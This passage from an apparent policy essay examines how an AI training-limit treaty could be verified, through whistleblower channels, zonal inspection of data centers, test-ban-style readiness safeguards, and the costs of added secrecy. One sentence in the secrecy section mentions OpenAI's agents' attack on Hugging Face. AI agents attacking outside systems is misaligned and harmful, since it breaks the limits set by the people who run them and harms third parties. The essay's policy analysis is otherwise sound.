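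This agreement's strictness makes violations harder for insiders to expose. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed earlier, 79 hidden H100s could finish a forbidden run in a year. They would cost roughly $2.5 million, based on the agreement's estimate of about $500,000 for 16 chips. A dozen people might be enough. Even at the leak rate from the FBI case, the highest Grimes found, the chance that at least one of them would expose the run within a year is about 0.3 percent. Such a project is closer to Portnoy's bombs in suitcases than to Melman's secret missile force, which needed tens of thousands of workers.

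Baker and colleagues address an easier problem because they consider only work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They favor narrow, confidential whistleblower programs, in which an employee would report a violation to the verifiers but not to the public. These limits might make the programs more acceptable to companies and the Chinese government. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective such programs would be, because this depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. They say the effectiveness of interviews depends on how well those people can lie.

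Scher and Thiergart are more confident than Baker and colleagues. They call whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective" and point to strong precedent. But the precedents support Baker and colleagues' caution. Insiders have often exposed secrets, yet Rotblat wrote in 1993 that no treaty had made reporting on one's own government a legal right and duty.

Anonymous reports are easier to check when the technology being monitored is AI. Rotblat wanted investigators to ignore such reports because they are easy to fake, but in a closed state they may be the only safe kind. An engineer could send the serial number of an undeclared chip or the address of a building, and inspectors could check it against the treaty's registry without knowing who had sent it.

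Melman's test letters would not protect a modern channel. They could reveal that the police had opened or stopped a letter, but the police can copy an electronic message without leaving a trace.

### What the law protects

American law only partly protects AI whistleblowers. A California law in force since January 2026 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law to protect AI whistleblowers.

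The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers informants a reward similar to Szilard's. It pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in successful cases with penalties above $1 million, and lets them stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer. An employee of an AI company could use this program if the company had misled its investors, but not simply because it had broken a treaty.

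None of these laws gives an American engineer a right to report to an international inspector. If the program were classified, doing so could be a crime. The United States would need a law that legalized reports to the treaty's inspectors, overrode confidentiality agreements, and limited how much unrelated technical information an informant could hand over.

The European Union comes closest to the old proposals. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, so employers may not fire or otherwise retaliate against employees who report one. Employees can also report anonymously to the AI Office in Brussels, a body outside their own national government. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes, where a government would be most likely to hide a violation.

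China's 2023 rules on generative AI services let users complain to regulators, but such complaints are of little use if the government itself is cheating. The counter-espionage law, which China widened the same year, covers illegally giving foreign organizations data that bears on national security, so an engineer who told a foreign inspector about a secret training run could be prosecuted as a spy.

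A workable channel in China would therefore need an exemption from that law, announced by the top leadership and repeated in the state media, as in Szilard's story. Informants would also need the right to leave the country with close relatives, because otherwise the police could threaten their families. Szilard's six-monthly appearances would still be useful, since inspectors can check whether a person is alive and free even when they cannot check why other people stay silent. Beijing could accept all of this and still frighten its engineers in private. But if it refused even to broadcast the announcement, other governments would learn something about its intentions before the treaty took effect.

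## Unequal obligations, insurance and added secrecy on the open side

Even with good inspections, Orland would probably know less about Corvia than Corvia knew about Orland. Orland could respond by asking Corvia to accept stricter terms, preparing in case Corvia cheats, or revealing less about itself.

### Opening a country zone by zone

Cold War disarmament talks often stalled over whether cuts or inspections should come first. *Arms inspection* (Finkelstein, 1962) summarized the Soviet position as "no more control than there is disarmament" and the Western position as the reverse.

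In the early 1960s Louis Sohn, a Harvard law professor, proposed a way to inspect a country's weapons without opening all of its territory at once. The country would divide its territory into zones and declare how many weapons each one held, without giving their exact locations. The other side would choose a zone, and inspectors could search all of it. Because the country could not predict the choice, it would have to declare every zone honestly. More zones would open as the country gave up more weapons.

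A US government panel, the Inspection Study Group, examined the practical problems of such a plan in 1962. Most of the inspectors would have to watch roads and railways to stop the host from moving weapons out of the chosen zone. Because guarding every zone boundary in a country would take too many people, the panel suggested guarding only the chosen zone, halting traffic out of it for a few hours and checking from the air that nothing moved.

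In an AI treaty, Corvia could declare how many advanced chips it had in each of ten zones. Orland would pick two, and Corvia would then provide the address of every data center in them. If inspectors had an 85 percent chance of finding a hidden data center in an open zone, they would have a 17 percent chance of finding it in the first year, just above the one-in-six chance that was enough to deter Corvia in the earlier example. If Orland picked two more zones each year, its chance of picking the zone with the hidden data center, if that zone was still closed, would rise from one in five to one in four, then one in three.

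AI work is harder to contain than weapons. Guards could stop Corvia from trucking chips out of a zone, but Corvia could still send the model out by cable. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 5.6 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link could transfer in under eight minutes. Inspectors would therefore learn more from counting the chips in a zone than from seeing what the chips were doing that day.

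The panel also warned that a country might gerrymander its zones, which would be easy with data centers because they are concentrated. In the Chinese plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai, one site was to hold 80,500 of the 115,000 chips. Zones with roughly equal numbers of chips would help, but negotiators could only equalize the chips that Corvia had declared.

Corvia might refuse because Orland could pick the zone it most wanted to spy on instead of the one it most suspected. Choosing zones by lot would remove that worry, but it would also prevent Orland from using its satellite evidence to choose. Corvia would also give up more than Orland each time a zone opened, since American permits already reveal where most large data centers are. Finkelstein noted that the Soviet system of government depended on secrecy, as did Soviet military strength. The Soviet Union never accepted zonal inspection.

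Another approach is to start with a weak limit that needs little inspection. In the 1957 disarmament talks, the State Department explained that the United States had proposed only a moderate first cut, to 2.5 million troops, partly because Moscow did not want comprehensive inspection at the start. An AI agreement could likewise begin with declarations of large training runs and add limits only as inspectors gained access. This would pose little risk to Orland but would also do little to restrain Corvia.

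### Unequal numbers of inspections

Treaties have often required countries to accept different numbers of inspections, usually by applying the same formula to everyone. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe based each country's quota on the units and sites it declared, so the Soviet Union, which had larger forces, had to accept more visits. The Open Skies quotas depended loosely on a country's size.

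Allocating AI inspections by declared compute would send most inspectors to the wrong country. The United States would receive about seven inspections for every one in China, because it has about 72 percent of the world's AI compute and China has about 10 percent. A better formula might use the gap between what a country declares and the highest credible outside estimate. China would receive many inspections at first but could reduce the number by opening its factory records. However, Chinese officials would have to accept a quota based on foreign estimates, and a rival can badly overestimate when a high number benefits it, as the US Air Force did in its 1960 missile forecasts.

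Deterring cheating would require only somewhat unequal terms. In the earlier example, Orland needed no inspections and Corvia needed inspections with a 17 percent chance of success. Making a violation as risky in Corvia as it already was in Orland would require inspections with a 56 percent chance of success (1 − 0.9 × 0.44 = 0.60). Orland could therefore ask for much less if it wanted only deterrence than if it wanted equal confidence.

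Rivals of similar strength have seldom accepted one-sided inspection. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms control agreements on the strength of their verification. START I, New START and the INF Treaty ranked highest, which the paper attributes to both sides having equal incentive and ability to demand strict checks. The scores depend on weights the researchers chose during a two-day workshop, but the ranking is plausible.

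The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which came fourth, does not fit the explanation well. Iran accepted intrusive inspections that the other parties did not, in return for sanctions relief. China might similarly accept extra inspections in exchange for something it wanted, such as American chips, but supplying chips would add to the computing power that export controls are meant to limit.

### The 1963 safeguards

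The 1963 test ban let the United States keep its weapons program strong in case the Soviet Union cheated or left. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty in their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, dated 12 August 1963, on the condition that the government adopt four safeguards. Each safeguard has a rough counterpart for a country that has agreed to pause its largest AI training runs.

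| 1963 safeguard | Counterpart in a paused AI program |
|---|---|
| Continue a vigorous program of underground tests, which the treaty allowed | Continue research below the treaty's limit |
| Maintain modern laboratories that can attract and keep good scientists | Keep research teams together and give them chips for experiments |
| Stay ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly | Keep the chips, code and data for a large run available |
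| Improve the ability to detect violations | Track chips, data centers and secret research |

The chiefs expected the Soviet Union to test secretly if it could do so safely, but they thought any progress it made this way would matter little if the safeguards were in place. In the earlier formula, the safeguards lower *G*, the gain from cheating. Without inspectors, Corvia faced a 10 percent chance of discovery. If Orland's preparations cut Corvia's gain from 1 to less than a third, cheating would no longer be worthwhile even at that low risk (0.33 ÷ 3.33 = 0.10).

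Better detection also helped the monitors because a cheater would need a wide margin of safety. In *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric)*, Gilpatric told a Senate committee chairman that there was no sharp line between tests the United States could identify and tests it could not. If it had a three-quarters chance of identifying a certain explosion, a cheater who wanted a three-quarters chance of escaping identification would have to set off a much smaller one. Similarly, a hidden data center should have to be well below the size that monitors usually find.

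The safeguards had drawbacks. The National Security Archive argues that the treaty made it easier for the superpowers to develop nuclear weapons because it turned underground tests into a routine event. The safeguards could also strain the treaty. In the early 1970s the Pentagon monitored French atmospheric tests in the Pacific, partly to learn about the effects of nuclear weapons. State Department officials objected that this was close to taking part in the tests, but Henry Kissinger let the monitoring continue, according to the National Security Archive (2013).

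The United States also became less ready to resume atmospheric testing. By 1965 it could resume some tests two months after a decision. In October 1969 officials cut the readiness program, partly to save money. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970) reports that, as a result, the commission and the Pentagon stopped their joint exercises and cut contractor support by about half. They now expected to need five or six months to resume early weapons tests and 12 to 14 months for high-altitude ones.

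The chiefs had worried in 1963 that a treaty would cause "euphoria" in the West and weaken its vigilance. The 1969 cuts partly support this concern, though the Vietnam War was also straining the budget. The lost readiness never mattered, because the Soviet Union did not resume atmospheric testing.

Insurance is useful only if a government is willing to use it. The *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, written weeks before the treaty was signed, warned that evidence of a violation would almost always be somewhat ambiguous. Even if American officials were convinced of a violation, they might struggle to justify leaving the treaty.

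### What readiness would mean for AI

A country could stay ready to resume large training runs quite cheaply, because the same chips can earn money by serving customers. A nuclear test site in the Pacific had no such profitable use between tests. At the speed assumed earlier, a million H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ operations in about 29 days.

Engineers' skills would be harder to preserve. In 1978 the United States was considering a ban on all nuclear tests. A paper in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) warned that Soviet designers could keep their expertise by secretly testing below the level the United States could detect, while American designers would obey the ban and lose theirs. It called the proposal "a complete test ban" for the United States but only a limit on the size of tests for the Soviet Union. This is the best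 historical statement of the fear that a treaty would bind only the open side, although it came from officials who wanted to keep testing.

Their argument suggests that an agreement allowing smaller AI runs would be safer for an open society than a complete halt, because American engineers could go on practicing legally, as weapons designers did with underground tests after 1963. But AI research is less separate from the dangerous activity than underground testing was from atmospheric testing, since better training methods found in the smaller runs would reduce the compute needed to break the limit.

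The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations in 2026 after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare for slowing automated AI research. The institute suggests defining in advance which activities would be too risky, then moving chips and people from those activities to safety work or useful applications. A government could reverse the move fairly quickly if a rival cheated.

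Several recommendations would prepare the United States to verify an agreement before it needs one. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on the technical side of AI verification. The institute wants government and industry to form a consortium that would fund research, share test hardware and build a data center whose work outsiders could check. In one proposed contest, teams would run small clusters under mock agreements, and the organizers would pay prizes for cheating undetected and for proving that someone else had cheated. The precedent is Project Vela, the Pentagon program that developed ways to detect nuclear tests. Finkelstein reported that its budget reached $60 million in one year.

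The institute also wants intelligence agencies to use satellites, intercepted communications, spies and chip sales records to locate foreign computing power and find out how other countries use it. This is the AI version of the fourth safeguard, and it would be useful whether or not China signed anything. It would also help if the two countries needed a quick agreement before better inspection methods were ready.

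Corvia could reasonably see some of these preparations as a plan to break out of the treaty. A country that can restart within a month may be insuring itself against the other side's cheating or waiting for the best moment to cheat. The Joint Chiefs had the same fear about the Soviet Union in 1963, two years after it abruptly ended a testing moratorium of almost three years and set off dozens of nuclear explosions within about two months.

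Orland's readiness would also be easier to see than Corvia's, because Congress would fund it in public while Corvia could prepare in secret. But the Soviet Union could read about the American safeguards in published Senate hearings, and it still stayed in the test ban. That is mildly reassuring, although resumed atmospheric tests would have changed the balance of power much less than a large lead in AI might.

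The two sides could make readiness less threatening by making large runs slower to start. If engineers connected the chips in small groups with slow links between them, as one proposed verification method requires, a large run could not begin until someone had rewired the building, and inspectors would have a good chance of seeing the rewiring. Monitors would also need to check the chips' work more than once a month, because a 29-day run could begin and end between monthly visits.

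Some of the institute's other recommendations would be harder to present as insurance. It estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones and that tighter controls on chips and copying might extend the lead to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would let American companies spend more on safety and give Washington more leverage. Both claims are plausible, but a Chinese official reading the document could fairly conclude that the United States wanted to slow China down first and negotiate afterward.

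### If the open side reveals less

American companies could also narrow the gap by keeping more information secret, and many already have. The average score on Stanford's measure of AI company transparency fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Press reports in July 2025 described tighter security at OpenAI, including rules that only staff assigned to certain projects could discuss them in shared offices.

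The gains from added secrecy are clearest for model weights. The Institute for Progress says AI companies cannot currently stop a well-equipped foreign government from stealing them, and that a thief could use a stolen model that automates AI research to improve its own models. It cites a RAND estimate that a highly secure data center for running such models would cost $37 million to $50 million for a trial version, or $277 million to $345 million for a larger one. Both are far less than the roughly $4 billion estimated for one data center building in Abilene.

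Withholding publications would probably gain less. According to the institute, leading companies in both countries already understand most of the general findings about how models improve. It wants American companies to publish as they did in 2020 and 2022, when OpenAI described how it built GPT-3 and Google published detailed results on how much data and compute a model needs. It would make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. Dale Corson's panel made a similar distinction in 1982.

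Limits on foreign staff are the bluntest measure against theft by employees. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. In September 2025 NASA confirmed that it had barred Chinese citizens with American visas from its buildings and networks. An AI laboratory that did the same would lose far more people than NASA did. The think tank MacroPolo found that more than a third of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China. Some of those forced out would probably take their knowledge to Chinese companies, which the policy would be meant to prevent. Restricting access to particular files would protect the same secrets without driving researchers away.

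Tighter secrecy would also make misconduct harder to discover, because rules that hinder spies would also hinder whistleblowers. At the leak rate from the FBI case, telling 50 people instead of 500 would cut the chance of exposure within a year from about 11 percent to about 1 percent. The Institute for Progress points out that neither California's AI law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

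In the treaty example, Orland was easy to trust because a secret violation would probably be discovered. If added secrecy made Orland as hard to watch as Corvia, a year without signs of a violation would barely reassure Corvia, and Orland's government could also gain from cheating. The treaty would then need effective inspections in both countries.

Those inspections would be harder for Orland to accept, because its laboratories would hold more secrets. As early as 1962, Finkelstein doubted that the United States could easily admit inspectors who might learn its industrial secrets.

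Orland could avoid much of this damage by choosing what to hide. A rival can do little with an incident report or a company's rules for how its models should behave, but it could use a stolen model immediately. The Institute for Progress also wants companies to publish how they divide their compute among training, other research and serving customers. Corvia could compare those figures with its own estimates of Orland's chips. One bill now in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would instead have companies send some risk assessments to the Commerce Department in confidence. That might reassure American officials, but Corvia would not see the assessments.
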